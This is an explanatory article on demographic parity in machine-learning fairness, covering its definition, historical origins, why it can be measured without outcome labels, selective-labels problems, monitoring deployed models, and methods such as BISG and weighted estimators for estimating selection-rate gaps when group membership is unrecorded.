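# Demographic parity: measuring equal selection rates without ground-truth labels, and what the measure misses

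## Selection rates and the definition of demographic parity

A model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people satisfies demographic parity when it approves, shortlists or admits the same share of every group. The groups are defined by sex, race, age or another characteristic that anti-discrimination law protects. Checking this condition requires only the model's prediction for each person and the person's group, not whether the prediction was right. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) note in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the condition because it is easy to check.

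### The model and its selection rates

When a bank decides whether to grant a loan, it knows the applicant's income, payment history and the size of the loan, but not whether the applicant will repay. A classifier is a rule that uses known features like these, X, to predict an unknown outcome. Most classifiers first turn the features into a score, R, which is higher for applicants who seem more likely to repay, and then compare the score with a cut-off, t. Applicants above the cut-off get the positive prediction, Ŷ = 1, and the others get Ŷ = 0. The whole rule is a function f, so that Ŷ = f(X).

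The score can come from a simple formula instead of machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, with a cut-off at 30 for people at risk of diabetes. The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the score alone doesn't determine it. If both kinds are equally bad, the best cut-off is a probability of one half. In the chapter's lending example, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. The lender loses money, on average, on anyone whose chance of repaying is below six in seven, so its cut-off should be about 86%. Lenders with different costs and earnings can therefore use the same score and approve very different shares of the same applicants.

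Group membership, A, is the characteristic by which an auditor compares people; the technical literature also calls it the protected or sensitive attribute. It can take more than two values, and one variable can combine several characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity. An auditor needs A to compare the groups, but the model need not have it as an input. Leaving it out does little to make the predictions neutral, because other features carry much of the same information. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of postcode, which often correlates with race.

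Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a lender, 600 of them from group A and 400 from group B. (In formulas the capital A stands for group membership as a variable, and the small letters a and b for particular groups.) The lender's model produces these decisions:

| | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Group B | 400 | 150 | 250 | 37.5% |
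| All | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 45% |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get a positive prediction from the model. Here the two groups' rates differ by 12.5 percentage points, and the lower rate is 0.75 times the higher.

### Labels, base rates and errors

Other fairness criteria need a third fact about each person, the ground-truth label Y. This is the recorded outcome that the prediction is supposed to match. It is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is 1.

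Bargh and colleagues give an invented example of a bank that uses a model to preselect promising mortgage applications because it has too many to investigate them all. The test data contain 8,000 past applications: 6,000 from people with long work experience, of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 from young workers, of whom 200 repaid on time. Comparing the model's predictions with these labels gives four counts for each group, which determine the rates.

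| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, preselected (true positives) | 600 | 60 |
| Repaid, passed over (false negatives) | 1,400 | 140 |
| Did not repay, preselected (false positives) | 1,200 | 540 |
| Did not repay, passed over (true negatives) | 2,800 | 1,260 |
| Base rate | 33% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |

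The true positive rate is the share selected among those whose label is positive, which is 600 of the 2,000 experienced workers who repaid and 60 of the 200 young workers who did. The false positive rate is the share selected among those whose label is negative, which is 1,200 of the 4,000 experienced workers who did not repay and 540 of the 1,800 young workers who did not. The selection rate is the share selected among everyone in the group, whatever their labels. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of such criteria, writes this rate as (TP + FP)/(TP + FP + FN + TN).

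In this example the selection rates are equal, so the model satisfies demographic parity exactly. However, it preselects the same share, three in ten, of those who repaid and those who did not, so it is no better than random selection at identifying who will repay.

"Positive" here means the outcome the applicant hopes for. Systems that predict default or another bad event often treat that event as the positive class. A false positive in default prediction is then a borrower who would have repaid but whom the lender turns away. Barocas and colleagues describe this inversion as a frequent source of confusion.

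### The definition

A classifier satisfies demographic parity if, for all groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The vertical bar means "given", so each side is the probability that a member of that group gets the positive prediction, or the group's selection rate. For the lender above, the two sides are 0.5 and 0.375, so the model fails demographic parity. With more than two groups, all the rates must be equal.

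Agarwal and colleagues use an equivalent form, which also appears in the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source software package for fairness measurement, under the title *Common fairness metrics*:

E[f(X) | A = a] = E[f(X)] for every group a.

E stands for the expected value, or average. The two forms agree because f(X) can only be 0 or 1. The average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so the average prediction in a group is its selection rate:

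E[f(X) | A = a] = 1 × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + 0 × P(Ŷ = 0 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).

The right-hand side, E[f(X)], is the selection rate among all applicants, which is the average of the group rates weighted by group size. If every group has the same rate, this average equals that rate. Conversely, if every group's rate equals the overall rate, the groups' rates equal one another. The two forms of the definition are therefore equivalent. For the lender, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.45. Group A's rate of 0.5 is above it and group B's rate of 0.375 is below it, so both forms fail.

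Two variables are statistically independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Demographic parity means that the prediction is independent of group membership, which is why it is also called independence. If the lender's decisions were independent of group, the share of applicants who are both in group B and approved would be the share in group B times the share approved, 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, or 180 people. The actual number is 150. Group A has 300 approvals instead of the 270 expected under independence. With the total held at 450, exact parity would mean 30 more approvals in group B and 30 fewer in group A.

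Independence works in both directions, so parity also means that knowing the decision reveals nothing about a person's group. For some purposes, this is the more intuitive way to understand it. In the loan example, group B makes up 40% of the applicants, but 33% of those approved and 45% of those refused, so learning that someone got a loan reveals a little about which group that person probably belongs to. Under parity, the figure would be 40% in all three cases. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines the condition this way, as requiring that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographics as the whole population.

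They also allow some tolerance. A model satisfies parity "up to bias ε" when the distributions of outcomes in two groups differ by at most ε in total variation, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. For a yes-or-no decision, this distance is the gap between the selection rates, so the lender's model satisfies the condition only when ε is at least 0.125. Barocas and colleagues mention another relaxation, which limits the mutual information between score and group, a measure of how much one variable reveals about the other. The mutual information is about 0.011 bits for the lender's decisions, compared with 0.97 bits for decisions that revealed the group completely. A gap in selection rates that an applicant would notice can therefore look negligible on this scale.

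Demographic parity can also apply to scores, before any cut-off. In Fairlearn's version for numerical predictions, the share of people who score at least z must be the same in every group, for every value of z. If scores meet this stronger condition, any single cut-off gives equal selection rates, though separate cut-offs for separate groups may not. Equal selection rates at one cut-off don't show that the scores meet the condition. For example, a lender that approves everybody has a selection rate of 100% in each group, however much the groups' scores differ. Demographic parity of decisions therefore depends on the cut-off, and a lender that moves the cut-off has to measure it again.

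Two criteria that use the label make a useful contrast. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed both. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Applied to loans, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to, and the formula places no condition on the rest. Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates:

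P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The only formal difference from demographic parity is that the probabilities are also conditioned on Y. This makes a large practical difference because nobody can compute either quantity for the 1,000 loan applicants until their repayment records exist.

### Origins and names

The criterion is older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, psychologists looked for ways to tell whether a selection test was unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces that literature and matches its definitions with current ones. In 1966, Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions of later performance were consistently too high or too low for some subgroup. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio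 of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same for each group. Thorndike's criterion can fail even when demographic parity holds. In the mortgage example, the selection rates are identical, but Thorndike's ratio is 0.9 for experienced workers (1,800 selected, 2,000 who repaid) and 3 for young workers (600 selected, 200 who repaid).

Also in 1971, Richard Darlington put the rival ideas into a common form. Each became a statement of how strongly a fair test score R may correlate with group membership A, given the correlation ρ(A,Y) between group and actual performance and the correlation ρ(R,Y) between score and performance:

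1. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y), which restates Cleary's criterion;
2. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y), which restates Thorndike's;
3. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y), under which group has no influence on the score beyond its link with performance;
4. ρ(A,R) = 0.

Darlington illustrated the four definitions of fairness with an example in which group and performance correlate at 0.2. If the test correlates with performance at 0.5, a fair test score would correlate with group at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 under the four definitions respectively, so a test that is fair under one is unfair under the other three. The definitions all agree only if group and performance are uncorrelated. The fourth is the only one that does not involve performance.

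Hutchinson and Mitchell recognise modern demographic parity in this fourth definition, which Darlington called "starkly simple" and did not dwell on. The match is inexact because zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. For example, two groups' test scores could both be normally distributed with a mean of 50, but with a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 15 in the other. Score and group would be uncorrelated, yet a cut-off at 65 would select about 7% of the first group and 16% of the second. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, however, zero correlation is equivalent to equal selection rates.

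The label-based criteria have a similar history. Nancy Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976. Work on formal definitions then nearly stopped. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, it was largely unclear when to prefer one definition to another, and researchers had come to doubt that statistics alone could decide.

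Computer scientists arrived at the idea again some thirty years later, by a different route. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) used parity to correct for labels they had reason to distrust. They considered training data with an unjustified link between an attribute and the label, for instance because a biased process had made the past decisions. A model that learns from such data reproduces the link, so they sought an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, and offered two methods for finding one. Dwork and colleagues (2012) formalized statistical parity as described above, but argued that it was insufficient as a definition of fairness.

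Because of this history, the criterion has too many names. *Machine learning fairness notions* lists statistical parity, demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as names for the same condition. "Group fairness" is a poor label because equal opportunity and equalized odds also compare groups. Fairlearn and Barocas and colleagues both record another synonym, "disparate impact", which is even more misleading. In US law, that term refers to a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification, and unequal selection rates alone do not establish disparate impact.

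## Why the measurement needs no ground-truth labels

Demographic parity compares only the share of each group that is selected, so an auditor can check it as soon as a model has made its predictions. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity also depend on whether the predictions were right. Predictive parity, for example, requires the same share of selected people in every group to have a positive label. For a lender, this means that approved borrowers from each group repay equally often.

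### What each criterion requires

Without labels, a lender can't tell true positives (TP) from false positives (FP) among the applicants it approved, or false negatives (FN) from true negatives (TN) among those it refused. It knows only how many members of each group it approved and refused.

| Criterion | What it compares between groups | Do the two totals suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Yes |
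| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | No |
| Equalized odds | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | No |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | No |

Every formula except the first contains TP or FP on its own, which the totals don't reveal.

The same thing happens with probabilities. The selection rate is a sum over the two possible labels:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 1 | A = a) + P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0 | A = a).

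Changing a selected person's label moves probability from one term to the other without changing the sum. The joint distribution of prediction and group therefore determines the selection rate. Of the lender's 1,000 applicants, 15% are approved members of group B and 25% are refused members of group B, so B's selection rate is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.375.

Demographic parity needs no labels, but software can obscure this. Fairlearn's demographic parity function lists the true labels as its first argument, although the metric is defined only by selection rates. According to the documentation of yardstick, a tidymodels package for R, its version keeps the argument only for consistency with other metrics. An auditor without labels can pass a copy of the predictions instead. Cherepanova and colleagues chose demographic parity for their work on tuning models to equal selection rates because it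 needs no labels.

### Two worlds with the same selection rates

Suppose 160 of group B's 400 applicants would repay a loan, and the model approves 150 of the 400. In world 1, all 150 approved applicants would repay. In world 2, approval is unrelated to repayment, as if the lender had drawn 150 names at random. Since 40% of the group would repay, about 60 of those 150 would.

| Group B | World 1 | World 2 |
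|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 150 | 60 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 100 |
| Would not repay, approved | 0 | 90 |
| Would not repay, refused | 240 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| True positive rate | 0.94 | 0.375 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.375 |
| Share of approved who would repay | 1 | 0.40 |

Only the unobserved repayment in group B differs between the two worlds. The applicants' features, scores and decisions are the same, so any method that uses only the unlabelled data must return the same answer in both. That answer is right for the selection rate, but for the true positive rate it must be wrong in at least one world, because the correct values are 0.94 and 0.375. If group A's true positive rate were 0.75, B's repayers would be selected more often than A's in world 1 and less often in world 2, so the auditor could not tell which group was worse off.

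More unlabelled applicants would not help, since even a million more could fit either world. Knowing the base rate helps only a little. If the lender knew that 160 members of group B would repay, the number of them among the 150 approved could still be anything from 0 to 150, and the true positive rate anything from 0 to 0.94. To narrow that range, an auditor needs labels or an assumption about how the scores relate to them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that impossibility theorems limit what anyone can estimate about performance and fairness without labels.

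### Why labels are missing

Some outcomes take a long time to arrive. A lender must wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then it has used the model to decide many more applications.

Other outcomes exist but take a long time to record. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, report that an expert needs 2 to 15 minutes to label a medical image, whereas crowd workers can label two everyday photographs a second. Labelling one hospital discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians. At 10 minutes per patient, one reader would need almost 4,800 hours to label the 28,766 unlabelled patients in their study. Auditors may also distrust the labels they have, for instance because biased decisions produced them.

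The hardest case is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision itself determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. Likewise, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

In the running example, the lender eventually sees whether its 150 approved borrowers in group B repay. These outcomes distinguish world 1, where all 150 repay, from world 2, where 60 do. They also let the lender check predictive parity, which concerns only approved borrowers. However, the lender still doesn't know whether the 250 people it refused would have repaid, so it can't check equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. In world 2, group B's true positive rate is 60/60, or 1, if none of those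 refused would have repaid, and 60/310, or about 0.19, if all of them would have.

Leaving out the refused applicants is worse than having no estimate. Everyone who remains was approved, so the true positive rate (the share of applicants who would repay that were approved) is 100% in every group, and the gap between groups is always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this and shows that other label-based gaps can also vanish among accepted people while persisting in the whole population. The paper leaves out demographic parity because a lender can estimate it directly.

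If the decision-maker fills in the missing labels with predictions, the error in a group's estimated base rate is the group's refusal rate times the average prediction error among its refused members. With B's refusal rate of 0.625, predictions that overstate repayment among its refused applicants by 10 percentage points make its estimated base rate 0.625 × 10 = 6.25 points too high. An algorithm designed to close the estimated gap can do so by exploiting this error, without changing the real gap.

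Evaluating a replacement model is harder still because, as D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the available outcomes come from the decision system one hopes to improve. The new model would approve some people whom the old process refused, and their outcomes are unknown, so even predictive parity can't be measured. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of funding. The first assumption fails if loan officers act on information that isn't in the data.

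Their data come from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and cover 7,414 personal loan applications made between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and the researchers could see whether a borrower defaulted within five months only for those. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of all applications and 19.7% of the funded ones. These three percentages are enough to work out that about 41% of applications from disadvantaged regions received funding, against 46% of the others, without a single default record. (Funding also required the applicant to accept the bank's terms, so these figures are not quite the bank's selection rates.)

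### Monitoring a deployed model

A model in use makes new predictions every day, and their labels arrive later or not at all. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring before predictions reach users from monitoring afterwards, when it is often possible to collect true outcomes. In the earlier phase, equal opportunity and equalized odds are extremely hard and often impossible to calculate, but selection rates are available immediately.

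In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that watch a sequence of decisions, such as a bank's loans, and estimate the gap between the groups' selection rates. After each decision, the monitor updates an interval for the gap, with a stated level of confidence, and the interval narrows as decisions accumulate. In their experiments, an update took less than a millisecond. A pointwise 95% guarantee applies to the interval at any single moment, so somebody who checks every day should expect an occasional interval that misses the true value. A uniform guarantee gives a 95% chance that every interval over the whole run is correct, but the intervals are wider. The monitors can also track equal opportunity, but the bank would then need to observe who would truly repay.

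*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that the common open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 evaluate a model at one point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias metrics for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. These alerts can miss a small but lasting problem. Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of 12 points, and every week's data show a gap of 14 with an interval from 10 to 18. Each interval overlaps the allowed range, so no week triggers an alert. The paper's alternative is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor, which adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds the tolerated level. Here the excess is two points a week, so the total reaches an alarm level of 10 in the fifth week.

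However, monitoring selection rates would not reveal that a model had gotten worse, going from world 1 to world 2, because no selection rate would change. A lender needs some labels to detect this.

### Estimating label-based criteria from a few labels

A small labelled sample gives an unbiased estimate of a gap in true positive rates, but often a very imprecise one. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example with two groups, the smaller of which makes up 20% of the data. In each group, 20% of people have a positive label, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. An auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of estimating the five-point gap to within one point, because only 4% of those cases, about 3,840 people, are members of the smaller group with a positive label.

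Their remedy combines the few labels with the model's scores for many unlabelled cases. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 turn out positive. Many models' scores are not, and they can be off in different ways for different groups. The method has three steps:

1. Use the labelled cases to estimate a curve for each group that converts a raw score s into a calibrated probability. The curve is 1/(1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s))), which leaves the score unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. Because the estimation is Bayesian, it yields many plausible curves instead of one, and the groups' parameters come from a shared distribution, so a group with few labels borrows information from the others.
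2. Apply each plausible curve to the unlabelled cases. Someone with a calibrated probability of 0.7 then counts as seven-tenths of a positive case.
3. Calculate the gap for each curve from the labelled and unlabelled cases together. The average over 800 such draws is the estimate, and their spread expresses the uncertainty.

Ji and colleagues tested this on six datasets and four kinds of model. They hid most of the labels, estimated the gap between groups, and compared the estimate with the gap in the fully labelled test set. They repeated this with 100 random labelled samples. The table gives some of the average errors for a small neural network, in percentage points.

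| Dataset and attribute | Gap estimated | Labels | Error with labels only | Error with calibrated scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), race | Accuracy | 10 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| Compas (reoffending), sex | Accuracy | 10 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Ricci (promotion), race | Accuracy | 10 | 23.5 | 14.6 |
| Adult, sex | True positive rate | 200 | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Compas, sex | True positive rate | 200 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
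| German credit, sex | True positive rate | 200 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

With 10 labels, the error in the accuracy gap fell from 24.5 points to 5.8 on average over the ten combinations of dataset and attribute. The error rose on German credit, but that test set has only 334 people, so 200 labels already covered most of it.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed shape for the calibration curve. If the true relationship has a different shape, the estimate is biased, and unlabelled data can't correct the bias. Ji and colleagues found that their uncertainty intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell ran a simulation in which the scores' relation to the label varied between groups and with another characteristic. The 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% with 1,000, because the additional labels narrowed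 the intervals around the wrong value. The method also understated the gap, so an auditor would have confidently concluded that the model was fairer than it was.

Gao and Gronsbell's own method, Infairness, predicts the missing labels with a more flexible regression for each group, which can also use information such as age or insurance type. Because the regression includes the model's yes-or-no decision as a predictor, the predicted labels match the real ones on average among selected people and among unselected people, even if the regression curve has the wrong shape. Gao and Gronsbell applied Infairness to a model that detects depression from discharge summaries, with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. It cut the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, the same reduction as increasing the number of labelled patients from 872 to about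 1,540.

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, gain precision by using the scores of several models for the same task together. With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases, their estimates of performance had 5.1 times less error than estimates from the labels alone. Within demographic subgroups of hospital patients, the reduction was 5.3-fold for sex, 2.6-fold for race and 2.4-fold for age. They also tested the method of Ji and colleagues, which did almost as well for race and age but clearly worse for sex.

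All three methods assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. A hospital meets this condition if it picks records at random for labelling, but a lender whose labels come only from borrowers it approved does not. The methods therefore reduce the cost of labelling but don't by themselves solve the selective-labels problem.

### What unlabelled test data must still contain

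"Unlabelled" means only that the outcome Y is missing. The auditor still needs each person's group membership, which many organisations don't record, and the model's decision at the cut-off in use. The test cases must also represent the people the model will be used on.

This last condition applies within each group. If group B makes up 40% of the applicants but 60% of the test set, its measured selection rate is still correct as long as the B members in the test set resemble B's applicants. An auditor can therefore include extra members of a small group to measure its rate more precisely. The overall selection rate would need reweighting, but demographic parity only compares the rates of the individual groups.

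Past customers are a poor test set for this reason. If the lender ran its current model on only the 450 people whom that model approved, the selection rate would be 100% in both groups and the 12.5-point gap would disappear. Coston and colleagues found a milder form of the same error. They simulated funding decisions and defaults for the Australian applicants, so they knew everyone's outcome, and compared several models on all applicants and on funded applicants only. The funded sample understated the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. That gap is a version of demographic parity for scores and needs no labels, so the error came entirely from leaving out unfunded applicants.

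Even a representative sample can go out of date. A group's selection rate is an average over the kinds of people in it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, K = k) × P(K = k | A = b),

where K is the kind of applicant and the sum runs over all kinds. The second factor depends on who applies. Suppose that half of B's 400 applicants have higher incomes and the model approves 60% of them, while it approves 15% of those with lower incomes. Group A's rate stays at 50%, and the model does not change.

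| Group B's applicants | Higher income, approved | Lower income, approved | Selection rate | Gap to group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| 200 more with lower incomes | 120 of 200 | 60 of 400 | 30% | 20 points |
| 100 fewer with lower incomes | 120 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 45% | 5 points |

A lender that advertises in poorer neighbourhoods could therefore widen its measured gap while approving 30 more people from group B, and one that discourages poorer people from applying could narrow the gap while approving 15 fewer. If a monitored rate changes after a model update, the lender can run the old and new versions on the same stored sample of applicants. Any difference between the results comes from the model, and the rest of the change in the rate comes from differences in who applied.

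## Measuring when group membership is not recorded

An auditor can measure demographic parity without waiting for outcomes, but still needs to know each person's group, which many organisations never record. A lender may therefore know every decision its model has made and be unable to compare selection rates between groups. It can estimate group membership from information such as names and addresses, or rely on applicants who choose to state their group, but either approach can badly misstate the difference in selection rates.

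### Why group membership is missing

Some laws against discrimination restrict the data needed to detect it. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives two examples. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally limited the data lenders could collect, to prevent intentional discrimination, and France gathers no racial statistics as part of a policy of race-blindness. According to Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, US lenders could not collect data on race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, but a separate law authorised them to collect it for mortgages. Mortgage records are therefore often used to test methods that estimate race.

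Companies also choose not to collect such data. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) mention as reasons the principle of holding as little personal data as possible and the fear of bad press. Even when an organisation asks, people may not want to answer. In a field study they cite, 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and African-American patients were less comfortable on average than white patients.

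### Estimating race from surname and address

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses US census tables to calculate the probability that someone belongs to each racial group. For a person with surname s in neighbourhood g,

P(A = a | s, g) = P(s | A = a) × P(g | A = a) × P(A = a) / Σ P(s | A = a′) × P(g | A = a′) × P(A = a′),

where the sum runs over all groups a′. Suppose that group B makes up 40% of the population. A certain surname belongs to 1% of B and 0.2% of A, and a certain neighbourhood is home to 3% of B and 1% of A. The product is 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.00012 for B and 0.6 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.000012 for A, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has a 91% chance of belonging to B.

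The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this can fail for broad racial categories. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. They still find the probabilities generally accurate. The method works less well for people whose surname and address are common in several groups. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that these people count almost equally towards every group's figure, which shrinks any measured difference between groups.

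The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method overstated racial gaps. To explain the overstatement, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared two ways of turning probabilities of group membership into selection rates.

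The thresholded estimator assigns each person to the group whose probability exceeds a cut-off q, such as 0.5 or 0.8. It leaves out anyone without such a group and then treats the assigned groups as real. The weighted estimator assigns nobody. Someone with a 0.7 probability of belonging to B counts as seven-tenths of a member of B and three-tenths of a member of A:

estimated selection rate of group a = Σ pᵢ(a) Ŷᵢ / Σ pᵢ(a),

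where pᵢ(a) is person i's probability of belonging to a.

Suppose that the lender's 1,000 applicants live in two neighbourhoods, North and South.

| Approved | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 220 of 400 (55%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 265 of 500 (53%) |
| South | 80 of 200 (40%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 185 of 500 (37%) |
| Both | 300 of 600 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

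The auditor sees only the last column, but knows from the census that group A makes up 80% of North and 40% of South. With a cut-off of 0.5, the thresholded estimator assigns everyone in North to group A and everyone in South to group B. The weighted estimate of group A's selection rate is (0.8 × 265 + 0.4 × 185) / (0.8 × 500 + 0.4 × 500) = 286/600.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Lower rate / higher rate |
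|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 0.75 |
| Thresholded | 53% | 37% | 16 points | 0.70 |
| Weighted | 47.7% | 41% | 6.7 points | 0.86 |

Thresholding introduces two opposing errors into the estimated gap. It assigns A's members in South, who are less successful than those in North, to group B, and B's members in North, who are more successful than those in South, to group A. This widens the gap. However, A's members do better than B's members in the same region, so mixing the two groups narrows it. Here the first error is larger. With a cut-off of 0.75, nobody in South would be assigned a group, so B would have no estimate.

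The weighted estimator makes only the second error. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, its error for group a approaches

−E[Cov(1(A = a), Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = a),

where Z is the proxy information (here the neighbourhood), and 1(A = a) is 1 for members of a and 0 for others. The covariance is positive if members of a do better than others with the same proxies. In the example, the formula gives −2.3 points for A and +3.5 for B, so the estimated gap is 5.8 points too small. If the disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours, the weighted estimator overstates the gap instead.

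Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The public records omit names, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, generally by more at higher cut-offs. The error was smaller at low cut-offs because the two opposing errors partly cancelled out, so a low cut-off is not reliably better. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants without an assigned group from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated the same gaps, since most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

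The weighted estimator is correct in large samples if decisions are unrelated to group membership among people with the same proxy values. This is always true when the proxies include every input to the model, because people with identical inputs get identical decisions. A bank that audits its own model can therefore get a much better estimate than an outsider who has only names and addresses, provided it can estimate group probabilities accurately from those inputs.

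McCartan and colleagues instead assume that, among people of the same race in the same neighbourhood, surname makes no difference to the outcome. Outcomes within a neighbourhood can then differ between surnames only because the surnames differ in racial make-up. Suppose that, in one neighbourhood, 90% of people with one surname and 10% of people with another belong to B. The lender approves 36% of people with the first surname and 44% of people with the second. If a and b are the selection rates of A and B there, then 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.36 and 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.44, which gives a = 45% and b = 35%. This reasoning fails if the lender discriminates by name.

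They tested their method, BIRDiE, on North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The most popular BISG method estimated it at 24.1 points and BIRDiE at 48.5. Results still depend on modelling choices. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which also used voter records, three versions of BIRDiE differed by 4 to 15 points, depending on the race probabilities they started from.

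Using assigned race in a regression can also understate gaps. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that each group's coefficient then mixes the effects of several groups. This pulls the estimates towards the majority group and shrinks the estimated disparities, even when most assignments are right. In linked voter and insurance records, the errors varied with a postcode area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and could widen or narrow the gap left after controlling for other factors.

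### Estimating group shares directly

Fabris and colleagues treat the problem as quantification, which means estimating what share of a collection belongs to a class without having to classify each member correctly. The auditor needs only B's share of the approved applicants and B's share of the refused ones, because

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) = P(A = b | Ŷ = 1) × P(Ŷ = 1) / P(A = b).

The lender approves 45% of applicants. Group B makes up a third of those approved and 45.5% of those refused, so it makes up 40% of all applicants. Its selection rate is therefore 0.333 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.375.

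The method has three steps:

1. Collect a small auxiliary sample of people who have stated their group, and run the model on it.
2. Train one estimator of group shares on the people the model approves and another on those it refuses.
3. Apply the two estimators to the approved and refused people in the deployment data, and combine the shares with the formula above.

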